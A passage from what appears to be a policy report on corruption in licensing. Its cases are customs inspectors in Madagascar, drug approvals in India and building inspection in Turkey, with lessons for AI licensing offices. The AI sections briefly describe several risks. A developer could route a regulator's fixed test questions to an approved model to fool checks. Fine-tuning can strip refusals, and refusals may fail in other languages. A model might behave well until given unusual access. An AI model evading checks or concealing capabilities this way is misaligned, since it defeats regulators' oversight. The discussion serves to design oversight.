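If the computer assigns files at random, an inspector should receive about the same share of every broker's files. Suppose she handles 8% of all declarations in half a year. A typical broker files 173 in that time, so she should receive about 14 of them. Random assignment would give her more than 22 about 1% of the time, and 40 or more less than once in a million times, so a count of 40 should be investigated.

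The published test allows for error in the 8%, which is only an estimate. Chalendard and colleagues drew 1,000 plausible sets of shares for the inspectors and simulated 10,000 random assignments with each set. They flagged a pairing of broker and inspector only if the real number of files was above the 99th percentile of the simulations for at least 99% of the sets. A plain one-in-a-hundred test would flag about seven pairings by chance, because 46 brokers and 16 inspectors make more than 700 pairings.

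The flagged pairings handled 10% of all declarations. A second version of the test, which allowed for the day of the week and the type of goods, gave almost the same figure. The researchers also ran the test on declarations where nobody had a reason to cheat. It flagged none of those for untaxed goods, and only 1% of those from trusted traders whose goods customs did not inspect.

An odd pairing does not prove corruption, so Chalendard and colleagues also looked at how inspectors handled the files. Files from brokers whose work was more concentrated on one inspector had higher tax rates, higher risk scores and lower declared prices. They needed more scrutiny, but when an inspector's share of a broker's files was ten percentage points higher than expected, she cleared them about 20% faster and was 2.8 percentage points less likely to record fraud, against an average rate of 8%.

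The test would not detect corruption if all 16 inspectors took bribes on the same terms, because brokers would have no reason to prefer one over another and the assignments would look random.

### Who took part and what it cost

The scheme needed a broker with an undervalued shipment, an inspector who would accept the false value, and someone who could send the file to that inspector. Most of the irregular pairings appeared in the computer's first assignment, which suggested that the IT department was involved. An outside auditor noticed that staff used the system's administrator account several times a day, when they should have needed it a few times a year, and that long queues formed outside the office of the head of IT, who had no official business with the public. The port manager's reassignments made the pairings more lopsided, and when the researchers showed him their results, he acknowledged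 that manipulation was common. The researchers inferred that bribes were paid but never saw one change hands.

Chalendard and colleagues estimate that if inspectors had treated the flagged declarations like the rest, those declarations would have brought in 26% more tax, raising the port's total by 3%. In a typical half-year, two inspectors accounted for 55% of the loss.

Those inspectors appeared to perform well. Flagged declarations yielded about $11,400 in tax on average, compared with $10,400 for all declarations, because brokers steered their most valuable shipments to the inspectors they had paid. A manager who ranked staff by revenue would have rewarded some of the most corrupt ones. An AI licensing office could make the same mistake if it judged its reviewers by how many large cases they completed, or how fast.

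### Moving the lottery outside customs

After seeing an early version of the study, the head of customs disciplined several inspectors and suspended the head of IT. On 18 November 2017 he put GasyNet in charge of randomly assigning files, using its own software. Irregular pairings fell almost to zero, and tax revenue rose.

About four months later, irregular pairings of brokers and inspectors returned. GasyNet's lottery depended on an automatic message from the customs system each time a broker filed a declaration. IT staff had learned to switch the message off temporarily, so declarations filed during that time never reached the lottery. This happened to 1,275 of 17,736 declarations, or 7%. Many of these went to the inspectors their brokers had favoured before the reform, while declarations that went through the lottery showed almost no irregular pairings. The bypass cost the port 2.6% of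 its tax revenue over this period, nearly as much as the original scheme had.

GasyNet exposed the bypass by comparing the list of files it had assigned with the list of files that customs had cleared. Better IT systems eventually stopped it. The lottery had never been rigged, but customs staff were able to revive the scheme because they still controlled which files entered it. Chalendard, Duhaut and colleagues (2020) similarly found that outside information helped to curb fraud in Madagascar's customs, but that corruption seemed to reduce its effect.

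### Records an AI office could publish

The random assignment of auditors in Gujarat lasted through the trial partly because researchers ran it. A licensing office that assigns its own reviewers could let outsiders check the process by publishing each application's developer, filing time, and reviewer code number, along with any reassignment and the name of the official who ordered it. It should also record which reviewers were available at the time. The Toamasina system kept no such log, so Chalendard and colleagues could identify suspicious pairings but not the files that someone had diverted.

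To catch applications that bypass the lottery, a second body should keep its own list of all applications, and developers should be able to confirm that theirs were entered. Neither measure would reveal anything about how a model works, so trade secrecy is a poor reason to refuse them.

But like the comparison of drivers in Delhi, this test needs many cases. Suppose an office has five reviewers and a developer files six applications. Even if the lottery is honest, there is about an 8% chance that some reviewer gets at least four of them, and with ten such developers, this is more likely than not to happen to at least one. The test could therefore work for an office that registers hundreds of AI services a year, but not for one that licenses a handful of frontier models. The smaller licensing office would do better to hold each draw in public, with the developer and an outside observer watching.

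## Medicine approval by regulators with few experts

A medicines regulator may be unable to judge an application even if all its staff are honest, because it has to read long files on chemistry, animal studies and trial statistics, and many poor countries have very few people who can. The customs inspectors in Toamasina, by contrast, were able to value a container, but some chose not to. Medicine approval is therefore the nearest established practice to a technical safety review of AI in a poor country. Proposals for an "FDA for AI" are based on the American drug agency, but few drug agencies resemble it.

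Many regulators with few experts base their decisions on the assessment of a trusted regulator elsewhere, a practice called reliance. Reliance can save staff time and give officials fewer opportunities to take bribes. But it works only if the product on sale is the one the other regulator assessed, and it doesn't stop a factory from later changing the ingredients.

### What an approval requires

In India, a company that wants to sell a new drug submits data on its manufacture, animal tests and human trials. Officials ask for whatever is missing, send a sample to a government laboratory and decide whether to consult outside experts. For drugs discovered abroad, the rules in force in 2012 also required a Phase III trial, the last stage of human testing before sale, on at least 100 patients at three or four Indian hospitals. Repeating the trial has a medical purpose, because a drug can affect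 populations differently. The cholesterol drug rosuvastatin reaches far higher levels in the blood of Asian patients than of Europeans, so a normal European dose can be toxic to them.

India had far too few staff to oversee its more than 10,500 drug manufacturers, according to the Parliamentary Standing Committee on Health and Family Welfare's *The Functioning of the Central Drugs Standard Control Organisation (CDSCO)* (2012). Each year, nine senior officers at the national regulator's headquarters handled about 20,000 applications (roughly nine per officer per working day), 700 parliamentary questions and 150 court cases. The division for new drugs had 50 people, half on contract, and was still asking for its first regular biostatistician. Only 124 of the regulator's 327 permanent posts were filled, and the health secretary told the committee that doctors did not want to work there.

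Smaller countries had similar problems. Before regulators in southern Africa began working together, they had large backlogs, struggled to keep staff and lacked the capacity to assess some types of medicine, according to *Regulatory Authority Evaluation of the Effectiveness and Efficiency of the ZaZiBoNa Collaborative*.

### How India approved drugs without the evidence

The Indian committee asked for the files on 42 drugs, chosen at random. The health ministry could not find three of the files, all for controversial drugs that had never been sold, or had been withdrawn, in some rich countries. The other 39 files had the following gaps, some of which overlap.

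| Shortcoming | Drugs, out of 39 |
|---|---|
| Nobody asked a medical expert | 25 |
| No major developed country allowed the drug | 13 |
| No Phase III trial in India | 11 |
| Neither a trial nor an expert opinion | 4 |
| A trial with fewer than 100 patients | 2 |

The sample covers less than 2% of the drugs approved in the previous decade, so the true share approved without a trial could plausibly be from 15% to 45%. Even 15% would be a high rate of non-compliance with a legal requirement.

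The regulator could waive local trials in the "public interest", a term no rule defined. It did so for 33 foreign drugs between January 2008 and October 2010. The ministry said officials looked at approvals in other countries and consulted specialists, but the committee found expert opinions for only five of the 33.

Officials also misreported foreign approvals. In 2006 the regulator allowed buclizine, an allergy drug, as an appetite stimulant for children. The ministry told the committee that Belgium, the manufacturer's home country, had approved the drug, along with Brazil, Malaysia and others. But according to the manufacturer's data sheet, which was in the regulator's files, the drug's risks outweighed its benefits for this use. Brazil and Malaysia had discontinued the drug altogether.

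Where officials did consult experts, their letters were often suspicious. Three professors in Delhi, Gulbarga and Kolkata recommended the drug clevudine in identical words. Letters about the lung drug pirfenidone came from four cities and were dated from 25 May to 19 June 2010, yet all reached the regulator on 2 July and received consecutive numbers in its register. In another case, an official told the manufacturer in writing to choose the experts itself and deliver their opinions, much as Gujarat's factories had chosen their own pollution auditors.

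The committee concluded that there was a "collusive nexus" between manufacturers, some officials and some experts, and that approval depended too much on officials' "absolute discretion". It traced no payments, and some professors may have just signed whatever a company sent them. The committee recognised some of the letters by their identical wording and others by their dates and consecutive numbers in the regulator's routine register of incoming post. The letters were confidential, so other doctors could not have noticed the resemblance.

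### Borrowing WHO's assessment

International buyers of medicine doubted Indian oversight long before the committee reported. In 2001 the World Health Organization (WHO) extended its prequalification programme from vaccines to medicines to help poor countries get generic HIV drugs, which are cheaper copies of existing ones. *Should Digital Interventions for HIV Self-Testing Be Regulated* recounts that most of these generics came from India and that many purchasing agencies did not trust the Indian regulators. WHO's assessors examine the file, inspect the factory and consider whether the product suits poor countries. More than 1,700 products have now passed.

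The best sign that prequalification works comes from laboratory tests. *Combating poor-quality anti-malarial medicines* cites a 2008 survey in which 3 of 83 prequalified medicines failed quality standards, compared with 29 of 48 that were not prequalified. Careful manufacturers are more likely to apply, so the programme doesn't account for the whole difference. But the label is useful to a buyer with no laboratory whether WHO improved the factory or only identified a good one.

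After WHO prequalifies a medicine, the company still needs approval from each country where it wants to sell it. It can seek that approval through WHO's collaborative registration procedure, which Zimbabwe and nine other countries began piloting in 2012. The company gives the national regulator the same file that WHO approved, and WHO shares its assessment and inspection reports, which the regulator accepts instead of repeating the work. The regulator commits to deciding within 90 days of getting access to the reports and to telling WHO and the company within another 30, according to *What makes joint assessment procedures attractive to the innovative industry*.

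A regulator may miss its 90-day commitment, but Zimbabwe's experience is encouraging. The country approved two new products for preventing HIV, a vaginal ring and a long-acting injection, and *Efficient regulatory approval of two novel HIV prevention interventions* credits WHO's prequalification with speeding up the review. Zimbabwean staff had also taken part in WHO's assessments and inspections, which taught them to do this work themselves.

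When a regulator relies on another body's review, part of the queue moves to that body. A product that United Nations agencies buy typically goes through three reviews, by an initial regulator, WHO and the importing country, although medicines can skip the first. The reliance procedure shortens only the importing country's review. Blaschke, Lumpkin and Hartman (2019), in *The World Health Organization Prequalification Program and Clinical Pharmacology in 2030*, warned that the growing number of products was straining WHO's own resources.

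### Sharing reviewers in Africa

Weak agencies can also pool their own staff instead of relying on a stronger agency's judgement. In 2013 the regulators of Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia started ZaZiBoNa, a scheme in which they assess a medicine together, with the applicant's consent, and issue a recommendation. Each country then makes its own decision. All 16 members of the Southern African Development Community now belong to the scheme, though not all are active.

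By October 2019, the joint reviewers had finished with 203 products. They gave 56% a positive recommendation and 20% a negative one, and companies withdrew the other 24%, according to *Evaluating the Success of ZaZiBoNa*. But 95% of all the products submitted were generics, and only four were new drugs. Comparing a copy with a known medicine is much easier than judging a drug that nobody has sold before. A frontier AI model is more like a new drug, so ZaZiBoNa's record is weak evidence of whether several small AI offices could review one together.

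ZaZiBoNa had assessed 333 applications by December 2021, and the median time to a recommendation was 12 months. *Pharmaceutical Industry Evaluation of the Effectiveness and Efficiency of the ZaZiBoNa Collaborative* describes this as much shorter than the times some member countries reported for their own procedures. The comparison slightly overstates ZaZiBoNa's advantage, because a company with a recommendation still has to wait for each country to register the product. ZaZiBoNa has no legal authority of its own, and *Evaluation of the Good Review Practices* notes that countries send the applicant questions about the same product at different times, which reduces the time saved.

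The African Medicines Agency is trying to do something similar for the whole continent. The African Union created it by treaty in 2019, and it began work in Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2025. It inaugurated its technical committees on 26 October 2026, according to allAfrica's *L'Agence africaine du médicament franchit une nouvelle étape* (2026). Cameroon Tribune's *Production de médicaments* reports that there are seven, including one for vaccines and one for overseeing clinical trials. By then 34 of the union's 55 member states had ratified the treaty, according to allAfrica's *African Countries Must Act On the Call to Ratify the Ama Treaty* (2026).

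Delese Mimi Darko, the agency's director-general, wrote in *Building Africa's Pharmaceutical Future Starts With Regulation* (The New Times, 2026) that the agency does not aim to replace national regulators or take away sovereignty. That probably made the treaty easier to ratify, but it also means the agency, like ZaZiBoNa, will depend on each country to act on its advice. After a year, the agency is too new to judge by its effect on approval times.

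### Deciding which regulators to trust

WHO grades national regulators on four maturity levels. At level 1, a country has some elements of a regulatory system, and at level 2 its system performs part of the essential work. A level 3 system is stable, well-functioning and integrated, and a level 4 system is advanced and keeps improving. Few African countries have reached level 3. Senegal and Rwanda were the seventh and eighth of the African Union's 55 member states to do so, according to GMP Publishing's *WHO*.

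A regulator must also reach Level 3 before it can become a WHO-Listed Authority, a more demanding status, as Devex explains. It must then pass an evaluation of how it performs in practice. In August 2025, WHO added the Canadian, Japanese and British regulators and put the total at 39 agencies (WHO 2025). The extra evaluation is sensible, given how little the written rules on business permits revealed about what firms experienced. An AI office that wanted to rely on a foreign reviewer would need a grading of this kind, and nobody has yet built one for AI.

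A list of good regulators helps a country only if those regulators have assessed the products it buys. In 2012 Uganda imported 96% of its registered medicines, 60% of them from India, according to *Registration and local production of essential medicines in Uganda*. Only about a fifth of registered products came from countries that had well-established regulators or belonged to an international inspection scheme. Since 2016 Uganda has reviewed documents instead of inspecting factories when the manufacturer is in a country with a well-established regulator. For most Indian products it needs WHO's assessment or its own inspectors.

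### Cough syrup and the checks after approval

Approval would not have prevented the poisonings of 2025, whether a regulator reviewed the medicine itself or relied on another regulator's decision. From early September, children in the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh fell ill after taking a cough syrup called Coldrif. A sample contained 48.6% diethylene glycol, a toxic chemical that can cause kidney failure. The permitted limit is 0.1%, as Scroll's *WHO warns against three contaminated Indian cough syrups* (2025) reports. The syrup has since been linked to 26 deaths, according to Hindustan Times' *SC rejects bail plea of doctor accused of prescribing cough syrup* (2026).

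The failure lay mainly in the checks that should follow a licence. According to India's financial crime agency, the Enforcement Directorate (2025), the manufacturer, Sresan, used industrial-grade ingredients and bought them in cash without invoices to avoid leaving records. Officials of the Tamil Nadu drug control department were often in contact with the owner but did not carry out the yearly inspections required by law. The state suspended two inspectors. ThePrint's *ED raids Coldrif manufacturer, TNFDA officials* reports that the state's anti-corruption police had arrested the acting head of the state regulator in a bribery case three months before the deaths became known. Nobody has shown that the case concerned this syrup.

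The state may also have been wrong to license the factory in the first place. It licensed Sresan in 2011, and the national regulator says the company then operated unchecked for more than a decade with dismal facilities, according to Editorji's *ED raids Coldrif manufacturer, TNFDA officials*. If the factory was that poor from the start, an inspector should have refused the licence.

Parliament had heard about the shortage of inspectors 13 years earlier. The committee found that India's states had 846 inspectors but needed about 3,200 to meet an official standard of one for every 50 factories and one for every 200 shops. In Tamil Nadu, 134 of the drug control department's 337 posts were vacant, and the state laboratory's only two machines for a standard chemical analysis were obsolete.

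Coldrif was not exported, but earlier contaminated syrups were, and cases in The Gambia and Uzbekistan came to light in 2022. In *Killer cough syrups, zero accountability*, Goyal and Raju (2026) investigated three Indian companies linked to child deaths in those two countries and in India, and found that none had faced any consequences in India. A manufacturer in that position can expect almost no penalty for using a cheap ingredient, however many officials approved its product beforehand.

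After the 2025 deaths, the authorities revoked Sresan's licence and arrested its owner, and in June 2026 India restricted sales of cough syrup to licensed pharmacies, according to Ensegundos.do's *Los jarabes para la tos que han matado 20 niños* (2026). A licensed pharmacy can still sell a contaminated bottle if nobody has tested the batch.

### What reliance removes and what it imports

A country that relies on a foreign regulator's approvals instead of reviewing products itself gives up little protection if its own regulator is bad, but a lot if it is good. Suppose the foreign regulator passes 10% of unsafe products and blocks 5% of safe ones. A national office then reviews whatever gets through about as well as Delhi's examiners tested drivers, passing 74% of the unsafe products and blocking 35% of the safe ones. If the two offices' mistakes are unrelated, the second review cuts the share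 of unsafe products that reach the public from 10% to 7.4%, but raises the share of safe products blocked from 5% to 38%. A skilled and honest national office that passed only 10% of the unsafe products it reviewed would cut the share reaching the public to 1%.

Reliance also gives officials fewer chances to take bribes. An official who has agreed to accept WHO's assessment can hardly charge for a favourable review of the file. He can still delay the decision, but WHO is expecting an answer, so someone outside the country can see that it is late.

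Companies choose whether to use the procedure, so a manufacturer with a bad product can avoid WHO, apply to the national office in the ordinary way and pay a bribe there. To prevent this collusion, a country has to close or narrow the ordinary route, at least for the most dangerous products. It then needs some way to admit useful products that no trusted regulator has reviewed.

When many countries rely on one reviewer, they all share its mistakes, and corrupting it becomes more valuable. In the earlier condition for a corrupt deal, *G* > *p*(*L* + *F*), the gain *G* from one false approval includes every market that accepts it. The reference regulator therefore needs better detection and heavier penalties than it would for its own country alone.

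A foreign regulator also answers to its own government, whose interests may differ from the importing country's. Denmark let a company make and export Deanxit, an antidepressant, while forbidding its sale to Danes. India approved it in 1998 anyway. Governments could likewise clear an AI model for export while restricting it at home, or refuse to approve one because a rival country built it.

Even an honest and careful assessment may not apply to the people who will use the product, as the rosuvastatin example showed. Since 2004, the European Medicines Agency has tried to address this by giving opinions on medicines intended for use outside the European Union, with help from WHO and from regulators who know the diseases in the countries concerned. The counterpart for AI would be a foreign reviewer that tests a model in the importing country's languages, since a model that refuses a dangerous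 request in English may not refuse it in Hausa.

Copying other countries' warnings is safer than copying their approvals. Other countries banned the diabetes drug phenformin in the 1970s, but it stayed on sale in India until 2003. The Indian regulator had little chance of finding such dangers on its own, since a programme to detect side effects that ran from 2004 to 2008 reported no new ones. The committee advised the regulator to watch for withdrawals abroad and act on them. An AI office with three engineers could do the same by suspending a model whenever a trusted foreign regulator does. It would sometimes suspend a safe model, but it could reverse that mistake.

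### Whether an updated AI model is the same product

WHO's procedure requires the product to stay essentially unchanged. For diagnostic tests, this applies to the name, version, factory, quality system, design, component suppliers, labelling and intended use, according to *Improving the efficiency of the regulatory approvals of HIV in vitro diagnostics*. Some manufacturers may struggle to meet these conditions because countries want different labels.

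An unaltered AI model can meet this condition better than any medicine. Two bottles of syrup from one factory may differ, but copies of a model can be identical. A computer can calculate a short code, called a hash, from the file of the model's weights, and any change to the file changes the hash. If the foreign regulator published the hash of the model it tested, an official with a laptop could confirm that a downloaded copy was the same.

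This doesn't work for a model that customers reach only through an API, because the official has no file to check. The office could send the model a fixed set of questions every week and compare the answers with those the foreign regulator recorded. That would catch a careless substitution, but a developer that recognised the questions could route them to the approved version.

Few models stay unaltered for long. Developers retrain them, and customers fine-tune them, which means training them further on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, and once the weights are public, anyone can do it without telling the developer. Retraining and fine-tuning both change the hash, and the foreign assessment no longer describes the model in use. A change of tools is harder to catch because the weights and the hash stay the same. If a developer lets an approved model run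 programs or spend money, the model can do things that nobody tested.

Under Indian law, an old drug with a new use counts as a new drug and needs fresh approval. The rule is sensible, but officials misapplied it. In February 2000, a manufacturer in Kolkata asked to sell a placenta extract as a gel and for additional conditions. Either change made it a new drug. Four days after the date on the company's letter, an official in Delhi replied that it was "not a new drug" and gave permission.

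An AI office that relies on a foreign review would often have to decide whether a change to a model is minor, and an official with that power could take bribes to say it is. The office could publish a list of changes that invalidate the foreign approval locally, such as any new hash or any tool the foreign regulator did not test. The list would remove most of the official's discretion, but developers would then need a new decision for nearly every update. Under WHO's timetable a decision can take 90 days, and by then the developer may have replaced the model again.

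## Building permits in Turkey before the 2023 earthquakes

Defects in a block of flats can go unnoticed for decades, unlike the contaminated cough syrup, which doctors and parents noticed because it killed children within weeks. On 6 February 2023, two earthquakes of magnitude 7.7 and 7.6 struck southern Turkey nine hours apart. More than 50,000 people died in Turkey, and more than 200,000 buildings collapsed or were heavily damaged, according to official figures in Duvar English's *Erdoğan expresses regret over zoning amnesties after collapsed buildings*. Some of the buildings that collapsed had passed inspection, while others were built in breach of the rules and had received an official pardon.

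### Who approved a building

A Turkish builder needs a permit from the municipality to start work and another before anyone moves in. For most of the last century, the only check between the two was by a "technical supervisor", an engineer or architect who took responsibility for the site. *6 Şubat 2023 Kahramanmaraş Depremleri Sonrası Yapı Denetim Sisteminin Değerlendirilmesi* (İnce and Soylu, 2024) recounts how the government brought in private inspection firms after an earthquake near Istanbul killed more than 17,000 people in 1999. Under a 2001 law, these firms review the soil report and structural plans, check the work against them, have the materials tested and report any breach to the municipality. The law applied in 19 provinces at first and nationwide from 2011. Government buildings and small houses are exempt.

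Until 2019, according to Mondaq, building owners could hire any inspection firm they liked, the same arrangement that had produced false pollution reports in Gujarat. At a parliamentary inquiry two months after the earthquakes, the opposition member Gökan Zeybek, an architect, accused the firms of cutting the official fee by as much as half and listing retired engineers who never visited a site (TBMM, *Kahramanmaraş Merkezli Depremlerin Sonuçlarının Tüm Yönleriyle Araştırılması, Depreme Dirençli Yapı Stokunun Oluşturulması*, 2023). He described columns in which workers had tied short steel rods to the top metre and a half so that the number of bars looked right. He also said that some municipal zoning officials secretly owned inspection firms, and that builders in those towns had to use these firms and got no discount.

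Nazmi Şahin, who heads an association of inspectors, told the inquiry that the full fee was only about 1.5% of the construction cost, or 1,500 lira for a flat that cost 100,000 to build. He wanted 4%. He had an interest in a higher fee, but Zeybek agreed that nobody could do the work properly for 1.5%. Şahin also complained that inspectors could report a breach but had no power to stop construction. In İskenderun, he said, a firm had withdrawn from a building about a third finished, but somebody completed it anyway and it fell in the earthquake.

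Since January 2019 the environment ministry has assigned inspection firms to buildings electronically. Each firm has a score that rises by the value of every contract it receives. The next building goes to the firm with the lowest score for that city and class of building. A draw before a notary settled the initial order. The ministry must approve the reason for ending a contract early, so an owner can't easily dismiss a strict inspector. The rule shares out work fairly but is easier to predict than a lottery, because a builder who knew the scores could work out which firm came next and time his application to get the one he wanted. Mondaq's account of the reform mentions no back-checks. İnce and Soylu interviewed staff at four inspection firms after the earthquakes and found that close ties with contractors remained a problem.

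The change came too late for nearly all the buildings that the earthquakes hit. Only three of the 11 affected provinces had inspection firms from 2001. The other eight got them in 2011, and buildings with permits issued before then stayed exempt even if work had not begun. Şahin alleged a rush of permits in those eight provinces in November and December 2010. He gave no figures but urged the inquiry to count the permits that municipalities had issued in those months.

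### The amnesty of 2018

In 2018, owners who had built without a permit, or had added floors that their permit did not allow, could legalize the building by paying a fee. Parliament passed the measure, which the government called "zoning peace", on 5 May, seven weeks before a general election. It covered anything built before the end of 2017 (LSE blog, 2023). *Unconditional authorization* (Aksoy Khurami, 2024) describes the process as uncontrolled and self-declared. Owners reported their own violations, the fee depended on what they reported, and no engineer had to inspect the building. The law made owners alone responsible for how their buildings would perform in an earthquake, according to Build Change (2023), a charity that works on safer housing.

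Accounts of what owners paid differ widely. İPA, Istanbul's planning agency, cites a Chamber of Architects report's figure of 26.2 billion lira for 3.1 million structures, or about 8,400 lira each. It also cites the responsible minister's figure of 7.5 billion lira from 8.9 million applicants, or about 840 lira each. Aksoy Khurami gives 17 billion lira and about ten million applications. The number of certificates is less disputed. Duvar English's *2019 video of Erdoğan praising zoning amnesty in quake-hit province goes viral* reports 3.15 million nationwide, including 294,166 in ten of the provinces the earthquakes later hit.

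Through the amnesty, the state gave up its power to make owners strengthen or demolish the buildings it covered, just when millions of owners had come forward and identified them. The amnesty did not make those buildings weaker, and many would still have been standing in 2023 without a certificate. But it also weakened future permits, because builders learned to expect another pardon. Parliament has passed 14 amnesty laws since 1948, one every five years on average, though some applied only to particular cities.

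Expecting an amnesty can make it worthwhile to break building rules. Suppose a builder can save 100,000 lira by ignoring the rules, with a 20% chance that the municipality will order a demolition that costs him a million. His expected loss is 200,000 lira, so he obeys. If he thinks it 70% likely that an amnesty costing 10,000 lira will arrive before the demolition, his expected loss falls to 0.2 × (0.3 × 1,000,000 + 0.7 × 10,000), or 61,400 lira. He then breaks the rules, and an honest official who refuses him a permit only delays him.

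Nobody outside the government can work out how the pardoned buildings fared, because the ministry has not published where they are or whether they met the building standards. A member of parliament later asked how many had collapsed, in a written question published by TBMM. In March 2023 President Erdoğan, who had praised the amnesty in the region four years earlier, said the country could no longer consider such laws.

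### Which buildings fell

Older buildings collapsed far more often than newer ones. The ministry's early count, from 14 February 2023, listed 9,146 collapsed buildings, only 132 of them (1.4%) newer than 1999. By September officials said only that more than 90% of the collapsed buildings dated from before 1999, and İnce and Soylu infer that about a tenth were newer.

About 47% of Turkish households lived in buildings put up after 2000 and 44% in older ones, according to a 2021 survey reproduced by the Architects' Council of Europe. On those figures, newer buildings collapsed roughly a tenth as often as older ones. This somewhat overstates the difference, which is still large, because newer blocks are taller and hold more households each, so they make up a smaller share of buildings than of homes. *Site Observations on Buildings’ Performance in Hatay Province After Kahramanmaraş Earthquakes*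 (2023) likewise found that buildings designed to the new code generally did well in one of the worst-hit provinces.

Inspection doesn't explain all of the improvement, because engineers by then also had a better code, ready-mixed concrete and ribbed steel. The figures on inspection come from Şahin's association, which has a reputation to defend. It counted 272 collapses among 151,990 inspected buildings in the 11 provinces, or about one in 560. That count leaves out buildings that stayed up but were beyond repair. Rediff (2023) reports that an international team found more than 1,000 buildings from after 2000 that had collapsed or suffered heavy damage. More than 200 people died in one inspected complex in Hatay, which was finished in 2013.

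Inspection firms had worked in both Adana and Hatay since 2001. None of Adana's 27,736 inspected buildings fell and many of Hatay's did, but Adana is farther from the fault and shook less. The inquiry heard that the code assumed a peak ground acceleration of 0.40 g (four-tenths of the acceleration of gravity) and that some places had recorded 1.12 g. Because the shaking exceeded the code's assumption in some places and was mild in others, whether a building fell does not by itself show whether it was honestly inspected.

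Some buildings had also changed since their inspection. Sahin and Elghazouli attribute many of the worst failures to later alterations, such as removing columns to make room for a shop. The inspection firm's job ended with the occupancy permit, and there was no law for periodic checks after that until 2022.

Schools give the best evidence that Turkey could build safely. Only about 5% of the region's 20,000 education buildings collapsed or suffered moderate or severe damage, according to Temblor, an earthquake news site. Hospitals on rubber and lead pads that absorb the shaking also did well. Public buildings like these were exempt from the private inspection system, but the state was going to keep using them, whereas a contractor sells the flats and moves on. Schools are also usually lower than blocks of flats, which may partly explain why they did better.

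### The trials

Courts were still sentencing builders and officials almost four years after the earthquakes. In July 2026 a court sentenced the contractor of a block in the Ebrar complex, where 123 people had died, to 17 years and 4 months, and two former municipal employees to 6 years and 8 months each, according to Cumhuriyet's *Ebrar Sitesi G Blok davasında 2'si kamu görevlisi 3 kişiye 6 ile* (2026). In September a court in Malatya convicted everyone in the chain of approval for a building where nine people had died. Anadolu Ajansı's *Malatya'da 9 kişinin öldüğü Madencioğlu Apartmanı davasında karar çıktı* reports that the designer and the technical supervisor got longer sentences than the contractor, whose wife and two children were among the dead. Two former municipal officials got almost nine years each. On 2 December another Malatya court sentenced two more officials to seven and a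 half years over a building where 16 people had died, according to Son Dakika's *16 kişinin can verdiği apartman davasında cezalar belli oldu* (2026).

Two men who had cut columns for their bakery received eight-year sentences over the deaths of 35 people, but the court then released them, as Hürriyet Daily News' *Court in quake zone frees column-cutters despite 35 deaths* reports.

These penalties are heavier than any the Delhi examiners or the Toamasina inspectors faced, but an official weighing a bribe would discount them steeply. Suppose a strong enough earthquake has a 0.5% chance of hitting his city in any year. The chance of one within 30 years is 1 − 0.995³⁰, or 14%. If a court would then convict him one time in four, *p*, the chance of detection in the earlier formula for a corrupt deal, is about 3.5%, and the punishment may be decades away.

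### Corruption and earthquake deaths across countries

Prosecutors in the Malatya cases sought convictions for negligence, not bribery, so the trials don't show how much corruption contributed to the collapses. Comparisons between countries give some idea. *Corruption kills* (Ambraseys and Bilham, 2011) compared each country's perceived corruption with its income per head, and found that about 83% of deaths in collapsing buildings between 1980 and 2010 were in countries more corrupt than their income would predict.

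The figure is a share of deaths, so it would need to be compared with the share of people in earthquake zones who live in such countries. A few disasters dominate the total, and estimates of deaths in Haiti in 2010 range from under 85,000 to 300,000. Ambraseys and Bilham acknowledge that poverty and corruption are hard to separate, since poor countries also have worse materials and less training. A building's safety also depends partly on corruption when it was built, but the corruption scores begin only in 1995, so the two researchers had to assume that corruption had been much the same before then.

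A regression can deal with some of these problems. Across 344 large earthquakes between 1975 and 2003, more corrupt countries lost more people, even after economists allowed for the earthquake's magnitude, its distance from population centres, how often the country had earthquakes and how developed it was. But inequality may be a further confounder, because an unequal country may have both corrupt inspectors and other reasons for weak buildings. *Earthquake fatalities* (Anbarci, Escaleras and Register, 2005) finds that low income and inequality both raise the death toll by making it harder for a society to agree on building codes and enforce them. It is reasonable to conclude that corruption kills people in earthquakes, but the number of deaths it causes remains uncertain.

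### Why a good record proves little

Ambraseys and Bilham call construction "a process of concealment" because each stage covers the one before, as when concrete covers the steel and plaster covers the concrete. A buyer can judge the kitchen and the lift but not the columns, and he learns almost nothing more about the columns from living there for years.

Suppose a flat is in a city with the same 0.5% yearly chance of a strong earthquake, and that such an earthquake would certainly bring down a weak building but not a sound one. A buyer who starts out thinking the building is equally likely to be weak or sound should still see a 47.5% chance that it is weak after 20 uneventful years. The same inspector's other buildings provide little further evidence, because the same earthquake would test them all. If the defect instead had a 5% chance of showing itself each month, two years without trouble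 would lower the estimate to 23%.

Inspectors with a good reputation therefore had little advantage over lenient ones, who were cheaper and caused fewer delays. Şahin told the inquiry that earthquakes were the only test of his members' success, and that before February 2023 they had inspected almost two billion square metres without one collapse. That record included five earthquakes, but it was weaker than it sounds because, for example, the Van earthquake struck in 2011, the same year inspection firms arrived there. According to Tanrıkulu (2025), one contractor charged over 14 deaths said in his defence that only five of his 62 buildings had fallen, and before the earthquakes his record would have shown no collapses.

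Voters could not see the danger in unsafe buildings, but they noticed the amnesty, which legalized the homes of millions of households just before an election. A mayor who enforced the building code would have imposed costs on his voters for a benefit they might never see.

### Quick and slow failures in AI

Users quickly discover many faults in an AI model. If it writes broken code or invents court cases, thousands will notice within days and some will switch to a competitor. A licence adds little protection against such faults, so a corrupt licensing office does little harm by approving a model that has them.

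Other harms are common but hard to see. A model that screens job applications may treat one group unfairly every day, but an applicant can't tell this from a single rejection. A regulator can find this kind of fault by comparing many decisions, without waiting for a disaster.

The AI dangers most similar to those of the Turkish buildings are ones that need a rare trigger. A model might give real help with a biological weapon, but only to the rare user with the skill and the wish to build one. It might also behave well until someone gives it unusual access to money or computers. Two years without an incident after release would be little evidence that a model is free of either danger, and the developer's reputation for accurate answers would add little. These dangers are the strongest reasons to license AI, and also the ones for which an approval obtained by bribery would be hardest to notice.

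A regulator can get some of the missing evidence by testing before a disaster happens. Engineers can drill a core from a standing column and crush it to measure its strength. An AI office could likewise retest approved models, or have an outside team submit a model with a known dangerous ability to see whether the reviewers stop it. Either check would catch a reviewer who had skipped the work, but not a danger that nobody had thought to test for.

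A government that licenses AI could also face pressure to grant an amnesty. If licensing starts after a model has millions of users, or a developer releases one without permission and people come to depend on it, withdrawing the model will be unpopular. Registering it for a fee will be much easier, and the next developer will expect the same treatment.

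## The American review of frontier models in 2026

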